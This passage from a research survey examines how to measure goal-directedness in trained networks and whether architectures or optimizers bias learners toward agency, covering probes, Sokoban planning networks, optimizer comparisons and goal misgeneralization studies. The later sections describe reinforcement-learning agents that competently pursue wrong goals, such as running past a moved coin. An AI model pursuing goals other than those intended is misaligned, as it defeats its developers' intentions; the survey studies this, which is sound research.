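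In their example of the mouse and the cheese, the mouse stands on ice and sometimes slips the wrong way. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change how one of them comes about, for example by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Keep the change in place for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it.
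3. Check whether the mouse's way of choosing has changed.
4. Repeat the test with the later effects cut off. If the mouse gets cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop caring about the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always respond optimally and break ties consistently, which trained networks rarely do.

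The corridor results depend on what we change and on whether the robot can learn. If we move the lamp and keep the weights frozen, "go to the lamp" passes and "always go right" fails. If we rewire the wheels so that the command "left" rolls the robot right, both can fail. A frozen network that chooses its command from a single camera image will send the robot away from the lamp every time, but a network with a memory might detect that the lamp is receding and correct its commands. If we retrain the robots after the change, both will probably pass, because the learner that once returned "always go right" can now return "always go left". Retraining tests whether the training process adapts, so it is a poor test of the robot that process originally produced.

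Adaptation also comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how many different goals one can give it. There seems to be no standard formula that combines these, but a simple score is the share of $K$ changes to which a system responds suitably:

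$$a(h) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,h \text{ responds suitably to change } k\,]$$

Deciding what counts as "suitably" again requires a prior over goals. A robot that wants to reach the right-hand wall has no reason to turn around when the lamp moves, so failing the lamp test shows only that it doesn't seek the lamp. Rewiring the wheels would be a better test of whether it wants to reach the wall, provided it can see which way it is rolling.

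*Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticizes Kenton's approach for another reason. The procedure requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same mouse example with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that testing how behaviour holds up under changes might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit familiar situations. For the corridor, we can easily combine the two approaches by moving the lamp and then computing MEG on the new episodes.

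### Looking inside the network

Internal tests use a network's weights or activations, usually by training a classifier, called a probe, to recognise the property of interest. They can in principle distinguish two networks that behave identically, such as one that searches ahead and one that recalls stored moves.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin with a definition based on behaviour. They generate some policies by choosing actions at random. They generate others by giving every transition between situations a random reward and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is how much more likely the reward-based method is to produce it:

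$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Computing these probabilities directly is usually infeasible, so the method trains a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. The classifier's estimated probability that $\pi_0$ came from random rewards is $p$. A variant compares policies for sparse rewards, where only a few transitions count, with policies for dense rewards, on the assumption that sparse rewards require looking further ahead.

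In the one-move corridor, $G$ is 1 for both robots. A rule assigns one move to each position of the lamp, so there are four possible rules, and with independent random rewards each is equally likely to be the best. Reasonable applications of published methods can therefore disagree about "always go right". It shows almost no agency under one test and may show a great deal under another, while a third test is neutral.

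In their experiments on language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, computing the loss on every token for some copies and on only one randomly chosen token per example for others. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations, making it a test of the models' internals. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier scored those trained on one token per example highest, those trained on ten lower, and those trained on every token lowest.

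This is good evidence that the density of the loss leaves a recognisable trace. It is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals, since none of the models had to pursue a goal over many steps. The method is also circular as a measure of a learner's bias, because the loss function is part of the learner. A classifier trained to recognise sparse losses will tend to give higher agency scores to learners that use them, whether or not their networks plan.

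Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal tests can work in general, because networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. But the tasks were simple classification problems, and raw weights may be much harder to interpret than activations. For instance, researchers have found representations of plans in the activations of networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

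However, finding a representation doesn't show that the system uses it. A probe might well recover the lamp's position even from the "always go right" network, because the camera image contains it. A stronger test would alter the representation and check whether the robot's move changes.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Two papers from 2025 argue that no refinement of these tests will reveal a fact about agency that is independent of the tester's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. It argues that each condition holds only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments. The boundary of a person using a stick could include or exclude the stick. Whether a system is the source of its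 actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, since even a broken thermostat could be described as wanting the room to stay at 20 degrees. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires the response to the same input to change.

The corridor results support much of this. "Always go right" was classed as a device under one list of goals and as a probable agent under another, and whether it counted as adapting depended on whether the boundary included the training process. Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also don't settle how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive usefulness as a possible principle.

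Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by asking what exactly a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could swap the cheese for another kind and watch, but every answer allows a more detailed question. As with training data, any finite set of test situations leaves many goals that fit. They conclude that a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, especially with several agents, where calculations like MEG quickly become intractable.

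These arguments rule out the claim that a learner has an absolute bias toward agency, but they don't make measurement pointless. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame can agree on which of two cars is faster. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

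### Comparing learners under a declared test

Once someone has fixed the test, we can measure by experiment how often each learner returns robots that pass it. The first two corridor learners trained on the original episodes. The first returned "go to the lamp" in 60 of its 100 runs, and the second in 20 of its 100. Suppose we test all 200 robots with the lamp on the left in half of the trials, and count a MEG score above 0.35 as a pass.

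| Target | Learner 1 passes | Learner 2 passes | Odds for learner 1 ÷ odds for learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot reaches the lamp | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Which end the robot reaches | 40 | 80 | 1/6 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | Undefined |

Each row is a correct result about the same 200 robots. A researcher who chose the target after seeing the robots could make either learner rank higher, so researchers should settle the variables, test situations and cut-off before training. Repeating the comparison under other tests then shows how far the result depends on those choices.

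Here the order reverses, so we can safely conclude that learner 1 returns more robots that follow the lamp, but not that it has more of a bias toward agency. To help decide whether the second row should count, we could rewire the wheels of the "always go right" robots, give them time to see that they are rolling left, and check whether they correct their course. If none does, we have little reason to credit them with the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and the first row is the better guide. If many do, both learners produce robots with goals, and the learners differ mainly in which goal their robots have.

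## Comparisons that change the learner and keep the data

If two learners train on the same data and one returns agentic systems more often, the data alone cannot explain the difference, so this comparison is the most direct experiment for detecting a bias toward agency. It works only if both agentic and non-agentic systems can fit the data, and if the two learners fit the data about equally well.

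### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose training data that both a goal-pursuing and a goalless hypothesis fit, such as the corridor episodes with the lamp always at the right-hand end.
2. Before training, settle the agency test, its cut-off and the largest training error that still counts as a fit.
3. Train each learner many times on the data, with a new random seed for each run.
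4. Record how well each run fits, then give every trained system the agency test on inputs where the hypotheses disagree, such as episodes with the lamp on the left.
5. Compare the whole distribution of scores for each learner, and report the runs that did not fit.

Average scores are not enough to compare learners. If every robot from one learner follows the lamp half of the time, and half of the robots from a second learner always follow it while the rest never do, the averages are equal, but only the second learner produces any reliable lamp-seekers.

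The number of runs matters too. Suppose $a$ of learner 1's runs pass the agency test and $b$ fail, while $c$ of learner 2's runs pass and $d$ fail. The odds ratio is $ad/bc$, and the standard error of its logarithm is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

In the invented corridor example, 60 and 20 passes out of 100 gave an odds ratio of 6, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 11. With the same proportions and only 20 runs per learner, the interval would be about 1.5 to 25. With five runs each, it would be about 0.35 to 100, so we couldn't tell which learner leans further toward agency.

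If the learners differ only in their optimizers, each pair of runs can use the same starting weights and example order, which removes some of the chance variation. Two architectures with different numbers of weights can't share starting weights, so comparing them usually takes more runs.

### What has to match besides the data

An undertrained learner can look like one with a different preference, so fit to the training data is the first thing to match. Capacity (roughly, the number of weights) and computing time are harder to match because equalizing one often makes the other unequal.

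Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ran into this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Three of their networks apply nine processing steps to each image. One uses nine different modules once each, another uses three modules three times each, and the last uses a single module nine times. The three networks do similar amounts of computation per move but have very different numbers of weights. The single-module network did worse than the other two. On harder levels, the nine-module network learned more slowly and trailed the three-module one early in training, but it ended up ahead, solving 94 percent of levels against 91.5 percent.

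Poor tuning can hide a real difference between learners. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks trained by SGD generalize about as well as networks whose weights are drawn at random until they fit the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make the network's outputs extreme, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and training stalls. With these starting weights, average test accuracy on a task with 16 training images was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for random drawing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while the accuracy of random drawing hardly changed.

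No method of tuning is entirely neutral, because identical settings may suit one learner better, while tuning each learner separately makes the settings differ as well as the learners. Reporting results from both methods would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice. In either case, the tuning should aim for accuracy on data like the training data, because tuning on the agency test would select for the bias that the test is meant to measure.

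### Sequence learners with a single example

*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) is an early example of the design. It studies networks that read one string of symbols and write another, trained on as little as one example to make the data extremely ambiguous. In one task, the example paired a string of 40 a's with a string of 40 b's. A network could learn to count the a's and write the same number of b's, or memorize the answer and always write 40 b's. Both rules fit the example, but they give different outputs for any input of a different length.

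Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each architecture 100 times and tested the networks on strings up to ten symbols shorter or longer. The LSTMs read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Some also have attention, which lets them look back at the input. The table shows the percentage of runs that counted correctly on every test string.

| Architecture | 10 symbols | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 40 symbols |
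|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0 | 7 | 97 | 100 |
| LSTM with attention | 0 | 70 | 96 | 99 |
| Convolutional network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than 90 percent of the convolutional networks and transformers memorized the answer, whatever the length of the example. Within a column, all the networks had the same data, so the difference must come from the learner. But the LSTMs went from never counting to almost always counting as the example grew longer, so they prefer to count only on some datasets.

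Counting runs gives no information when no run follows either rule perfectly, as happened with the LSTMs without attention and the ten-symbol example. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured description length, the amount of information needed to send someone a rule's answers with the learner's help. The sender and the receiver have identical copies of the learner, trained on the same examples. Sending the next answer costs more if the learner considered that answer improbable. Both copies then retrain with the new answer included, and the process repeats. The total is

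$$L(D) = -\sum_{t=2}^{k} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t) + c$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the learner's prediction after the first $t-1$ answers, and $c$ is the fixed cost of the first. The learner is biased toward the rule with the smaller total. For the LSTMs without attention and the ten-symbol example, memorizing cost 49 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits) and counting cost 88. The measure found a clear preference that the count of perfect runs had missed.

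To use it in the corridor, we would train a robot on the original episodes and then add episodes with the lamp on the left, in one run with "left" as the correct move and in another with "right". Suppose the trained network gives "left" a probability of 60 percent in the first new episode. That episode then adds 0.51 nats to the total for "go to the lamp" and 0.92 to the total for "always go right". The difference, 0.41, is the natural logarithm of the odds of "left", 1.5. What later episodes add depends on how fast the learner picks up each rule once the data support it, so a small total can reflect fast learning as well as a preference on ambiguous data.

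Another of their tasks used strings such as aaaabaaaa, where the answer is b. Because b is both the middle symbol and the fifth, testing on shorter or longer strings reveals which rule a network learned. Every convolutional network learned the "fifth symbol" rule, while 69 percent of the transformers and 30 percent of the LSTMs with attention learned the "middle symbol" rule perfectly.

Changing the network's width or number of layers had little effect on which rule it learned, reversing a preference in only 3 of 136 settings. Dropout mattered more. LSTMs favoured "middle symbol" with heavy dropout and had no clear preference without it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think this explains why an earlier study, which used little dropout, reached the opposite conclusion about LSTMs.

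They also replaced their optimizer, Adam, with SGD. Most of the learners then failed to fit even these tiny training sets, and the few that succeeded had the same preferences as before, so this test gives little evidence about the optimizer's effect. None of the rules in the study involves a goal, so the results give no direct evidence about agency, but the same design would work for rules that do.

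### Architectures that learn Sokoban

Sokoban comes closer to agency because a good player has to choose moves for their later consequences. Guez and colleagues trained several architectures by reinforcement learning on the same 900,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Their best network, DRC, is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next, and this memory has the same layout as the puzzle's grid. The ResNet and the plain convolutional network are feedforward, so they keep no memory between moves. Three other networks are structured to imitate a planning method.

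| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which imitates forward simulation | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, which imitates a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, which imitates dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning structure did worse than every general-purpose network except the LSTM. A designer's intention to favour planning is therefore poor evidence that the learner favours it.

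Guez and colleagues also looked for behavioural signs of planning, such as benefiting from extra time. They forced the trained networks to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. DRC then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simple LSTM did not improve.

Part of DRC's lead comes from how far its training had progressed. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and ResNet for two billion steps. At the end, DRC solved 76.6 percent of medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4 percent. But DRC had reached the ResNet's final score on ordinary levels, 97.9 percent, after 500 million steps, when it solved 66.6 percent of medium levels. Comparing the networks at the same score on ordinary levels therefore cuts the gap on medium levels from about 17 points to about 7. These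 figures are rough because they come from only one network of each type.

### Plans inside the networks

A network can play well without representing a plan, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC's internal representations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They found that DRC forms internal plans for pushing boxes to targets, and that changing these plans steers its behaviour.

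Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict from DRC's activations which way each box would later move. It predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations so that the probe gave a different direction. The box moved in the new direction in 49 percent of cases. The alterations seemed less likely to work when the new direction would trap a box, so the researchers also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and found that it was 82.5 percent of the time.

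They found strong evidence that DRC has a plan but little evidence that it searches for one, which would mean generating several plans, estimating their value and choosing the best. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of how DRC builds its plan. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can take over. They found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different seeds. This mechanism is closer to search than the earlier results suggested, but it still doesn't show that the network compares the values of complete plans.

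The 2024 study's probe also found a plan in the feedforward ResNet, scoring 84.5 out of 100, against 86.4 for DRC. The scores come from levels of different difficulty, and the appendix describes no test in which changing the ResNet's plan changed its moves. Still, the two architectures may differ mainly in how they plan rather than whether they do. DRC improves its plan over several steps, while the ResNet works one out from scratch at every move.

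This makes extra thinking time a poor test for comparing the two architectures. A ResNet shown the same image twice does the same calculation twice, so it would fail the test even if it planned well. An agency test for comparing two architectures should be passable by either.

### Why shared levels are not enough

In reinforcement learning, a network's moves affect which positions it trains on, so DRC and the ResNet had different data even though they had the same levels. The data also may not have been ambiguous, because these networks, with between one and about three million weights, are presumably too small to memorize a separate solution for each of 900,000 levels. If so, training on that many levels mostly shows how well each architecture learns to solve Sokoban, and gives little evidence about what it tends to learn when a goalless solution would also fit.

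Smaller training sets are easier to memorize. Guez and colleagues trained two versions of DRC on only 10,000 levels. The larger version's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller version's was 33.5 points lower. The larger version plausibly relied more on a general method and less on what it had memorized than the smaller one did.

Guez and colleagues also trained both versions to imitate an expert player, so neither network's own moves affected its data. The two had similar training errors on small datasets, but the larger one again predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the full procedure for something like agency, because the data were ambiguous, the fit was similar, and the new levels could separate memorized moves from a method that responds to the layout. However,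 the larger version had about 300,000 more weights and used about three times as much computing. Predicting an expert's next move is also a weak test of agency, because a network might do it through good pattern recognition, without a plan.

### Guess and check

To isolate the optimizer's contribution, one can compare it with "guess and check", a method that adds almost no bias of its own. Guess and check turns the random-weight reference measure into a learner by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. It doesn't use gradient descent, so any bias in the networks it returns comes from the architecture and the distribution of random weights.

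According to the volume hypothesis, this would be enough for good generalization because, among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more of weight space than those that don't.

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that answers yes or no at random fits 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 examples about once in four billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 training images and only two categories, such as handwritten 0s and 7s. They varied the width and depth of the networks, and attributed an effect to the architecture if it appeared with both SGD and guess and check, or to SGD if it appeared only with SGD.

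Making the networks wider improved test accuracy under SGD but hardly changed it under guess and check. Making them deeper lowered accuracy under guess and check, and under SGD either lowered it or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture. They also ran SGD starting from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD still improved nearly all of them.

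The benefit of width appears only when a wide network is trained with SGD, so one could equally call it an interaction between the architecture and the optimizer. Separating these effects requires a crossed design.

The corridor robot is small enough for guess and check to be practical. We would draw robots with random weights, keep those that go right in all the original episodes, and then move the lamp. Suppose 20 of 100 such robots follow the lamp, compared with 60 of 100 robots that have the same architecture but were trained by SGD. SGD would then have multiplied the odds of getting a lamp-seeker by 6. If both methods gave 60, the architecture and the random weights would be enough to explain the preference for the lamp.

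### Width, depth and the amount of data

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved two results about guess and check for a simplified kind of network. The network is a product of $d$ matrices, and its task is to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. Let $k$ be the width of the inner matrices. For random weights from a normal distribution, and under certain conditions on the network,

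$$\Pr[\text{generalizes} \mid \text{fits}] - \Pr[\text{generalizes}] = O(1/\sqrt{k})$$

In a very wide network, fitting the data barely raises the chance of good generalization, because a product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers. Fitting the measured part therefore gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent can still generalize well in such networks, so the optimizer is provably necessary in this case.

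Depth has the opposite effect. If the hidden matrix has rank one (every row is a multiple of a single row), the chance that a fitting network generalizes badly shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so deep random networks already favour solutions with roughly the right rank.

Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts guess and check, while this theorem shows that it can help. The results don't contradict each other, because the theorem assumes linear networks, rescaled weights and a hidden matrix with the structure that deep products tend to have. Depth might likewise help or hinder agency, depending on whether deep random networks are more likely to have the kind of goal that fits the data.

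The amount of data matters as well. SGD had a clear advantage on Peleg and Hein's small datasets, but Yang and colleagues (2026), using much larger ones, found that typical fitting networks often generalize at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues covered the range in between and found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew, which may reconcile the two results.

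One exception was a deeper network learning handwritten digits, where the advantage fell from 25.7 points with 30 images to 8.3 with 300, then rose to 12.6 with 600. The advantage also depended on the gradient method. In their basic network with 600 digit images, it fell from 13.5 points to 6.7 when each update used a small batch instead of all the images. Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that random sampling also improved with wider networks. Even with their two-valued weights, the longest calculation took 645 hours, so nobody is likely to repeat this soon for a large language model.

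If agency followed the same pattern as accuracy, the choice of optimizer would matter most when data are scarce. It may not follow that pattern, because more data of the same kind usually narrow down how a network classifies ordinary images but would leave the corridor episodes as ambiguous as before.

### Comparing one optimizer with another

Guess and check is useful for finding causes, but developers choose between practical optimizers. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they produce. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can end at different ones, whereas every good optimizer reaches the same lowest point on a bowl-shaped loss.

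In one example, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, and tuned each optimizer separately. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions, even when all three optimizers started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues offer this example to illustrate their argument rather than as a thorough test.

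Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a fast optimizer that developers have used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix, an optimizer computes a matrix of proposed changes, $G$, which one can write as $G = USV^\top$. The diagonal matrix $S$ says how strong the change is in each direction. Ordinary gradient descent keeps these strengths, while Muon aims to make them all equal:

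$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. Muon therefore lacks a simplicity bias that gradient descent has, in which the solution starts simple and grows more complex in stages.

To see whether this affects what a network learns, Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel. The pixel's position also indicated the correct answer, so a network could rely on either the digit or the pixel. In the test images, the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one shown. By the end of training, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, although both had the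 same data.

SGD does not generally avoid shortcuts. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon's network became better than SGD's at recognizing digits without the pixel. SGD learns the stronger pattern first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. As with the LSTMs, changing the data reversed the ranking of the learners.

Another experiment compared SGD and the simplified Muon on a network with seven input sources and seven output sources, all sharing a middle layer. The task was the same for every input-output pair, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Both learners fitted those 14 perfectly. SGD's network also gave correct answers for the other 35, while the simplified Muon's generally didn't.

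The effect on agency is hard to predict from this. If "always go right" is the stronger pattern in the corridor episodes, SGD might learn it first and have little error left to correct, while Muon might learn to follow the lamp as well. If the lamp is the stronger pattern, SGD might favour it more than Muon does. Training a model with each optimizer from the same starting weights and then moving the lamp would show which happens.

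### What a comparison of agency would need

Only the Sokoban studies measured anything close to agency, and most of their evidence concerns a single recurrent architecture. The others measured accuracy, forgetting, or which of several rules a network learned, where none of the rules involved a goal. They show that the method can detect a learner's biases, but not that any learner is biased toward goal-directedness. None of the studies described here compares goal-directedness between architectures or optimizers on identical data.

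Such an experiment looks feasible with existing tools. Taufeeque and colleagues have published optimal solutions to a large set of Sokoban levels. One could train recurrent and feedforward networks to imitate the solutions to about a thousand levels, using many seeds and stopping each network at the same training error. One version would give the architectures equal numbers of weights, and another equal computing time. Neither architecture could gain an advantage by gathering its own data, because both would learn from the same solutions.

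The agency test would move a wall or a target so that the original solution no longer works. A network that had memorized its moves would keep making them, while one that chose moves for their consequences would often find another route. Some networks might fail only because the new level is too hard, so the test should include changes that require only a small detour. If one architecture's networks still found working routes more often than another's, that would be evidence of a stronger fit-relative bias toward agency, at least for Sokoban.

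## Comparisons that change the data, or both data and learner

An experiment on fixed data can reveal which of two hypotheses a learner prefers, but if every run returns the same hypothesis, it can't distinguish a moderate preference from an overwhelming one. To measure the strength of the preference, as Turney proposed, we can keep the learner the same and add training data that contradict the preferred hypothesis until the learner abandons it.

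### How much data overturns a preference

In the corridor, episodes with the lamp at the left-hand end provide such evidence, because "always go right" fails in them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training episodes with the lamp on the left, and $q_L(\alpha)$ the share of runs that return a robot that follows the lamp. One measure of the learner's preference for "always go right" is the smallest share that makes following the lamp the usual result:

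$$\alpha^* = \min\{\,\alpha : q_L(\alpha) \ge 1/2\,\}$$

In an invented example, learner 2 returns 20 lamp-seekers in 100 runs when the lamp is always on the right, 30 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 percent, 65 at 1 percent and 100 at 10 percent, so its threshold lies between 0.1 and 1 percent. Learner 1 returned 60 lamp-seekers with no such episodes, so its threshold is zero. Measuring learner 1's preference for the lamp would require the opposite evidence, from episodes that reward the robot for ignoring a lamp on the left, as in Turney's test.

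An idealized Bayesian learner responds to the number of contradicting episodes, not their share of the data. If each hypothesis allows for a wrong move with probability $e$, every episode with the lamp on the left multiplies the odds of "go to the lamp" by $(1-e)/e$. When $e$ is 1 percent, that factor is 99, so two such episodes are enough to overturn a 1,000 to 1 preference against it, regardless of how many ordinary episodes the data contains.

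Real networks are less responsive to rare evidence. Training reduces the average error, and if the lamp is on the left in one episode out of 1,000, "always go right" has an error of only 0.1 percent. Training may stop before it corrects such a small error. A threshold can therefore reflect how thoroughly the learner was trained as well as its bias. Researchers should report both the share and the number of contradicting episodes.

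### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments of this kind concern goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the networks generally ignored it and ran to the end.

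Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. The researchers did not test any share between 0 and 2 percent, so this learner's threshold could be well below 2 percent.

Both the kind and the amount of contradicting data matter. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins everywhere else too. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained networks with the cheese always in the top right corner, then let it appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The networks kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

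These experiments are more about which goal a network learns than whether it learns one. For example, a network that heads for the corner of an unfamiliar maze still has to find a way around the walls. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A network that scores badly in a new environment meets the definition only if some goal explains its behaviour there better than a fixed rule does.

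### Varying the share of informative levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured thresholds more directly. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can score poorly on the right one. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines, and tested the networks only on distinguishing levels.

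Standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, gave these approximate thresholds:

| Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually works in training | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The threshold differed by a factor of ten even though the networks were similar and the training method was the same, so it would be misleading to describe a learner's preference for wrong goals with a single number. The strength of the preference depends on which two hypotheses are being compared and on the kind of data.

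The researchers also proved that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still score well enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and whether training finds it depends on the learner.

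Two other training methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. Both favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the network's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's policy, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected score. A network that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In the corner task, every version of these methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, worked in all three tasks even at 0.001 percent. But when it estimated the best score from experience, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests task.

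These methods work mainly by changing which levels the network trains on. Whether they give the learner a weaker preference for the corner therefore depends, as with the mirrored corridor episodes, on whether that change counts as part of the learner or part of the data.

### One learner and 108 training histories

Changing the data can also show how a preference forms. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a new maze of 8 by 8 cells each episode. The network saw the maze as an image, earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each move that did not reach it.

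Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects, and the researchers trained one network, or agent, to reach each. They then trained eight copies of each agent to reach a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Every agent had the same architecture and training algorithm, and each training history had one random seed.

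The test mazes contained two objects instead of one. Adding a colour and two shapes that never appeared as training goals brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 episodes per agent and counted how often the agent reached each object first, or reached neither.

To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $V$, like a chess player's Elo rating. The scores imply that the agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

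$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

This is a demanding kind of consistency. If an agent favours a red cross over a blue ring by 3 to 1, and the blue ring over a black diamond by 2 to 1, it must favour the red cross over the black diamond by 6 to 1. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring, the ring to the diamond and the diamond to the cross.

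Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This average excludes near-ties and covers nearly 300 agents, including the 108 in the main analysis and others that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Training did not require a consistent ranking of objects, and the 108 agents had never met two objects in one maze.

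### How earlier goals shape later ones

Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

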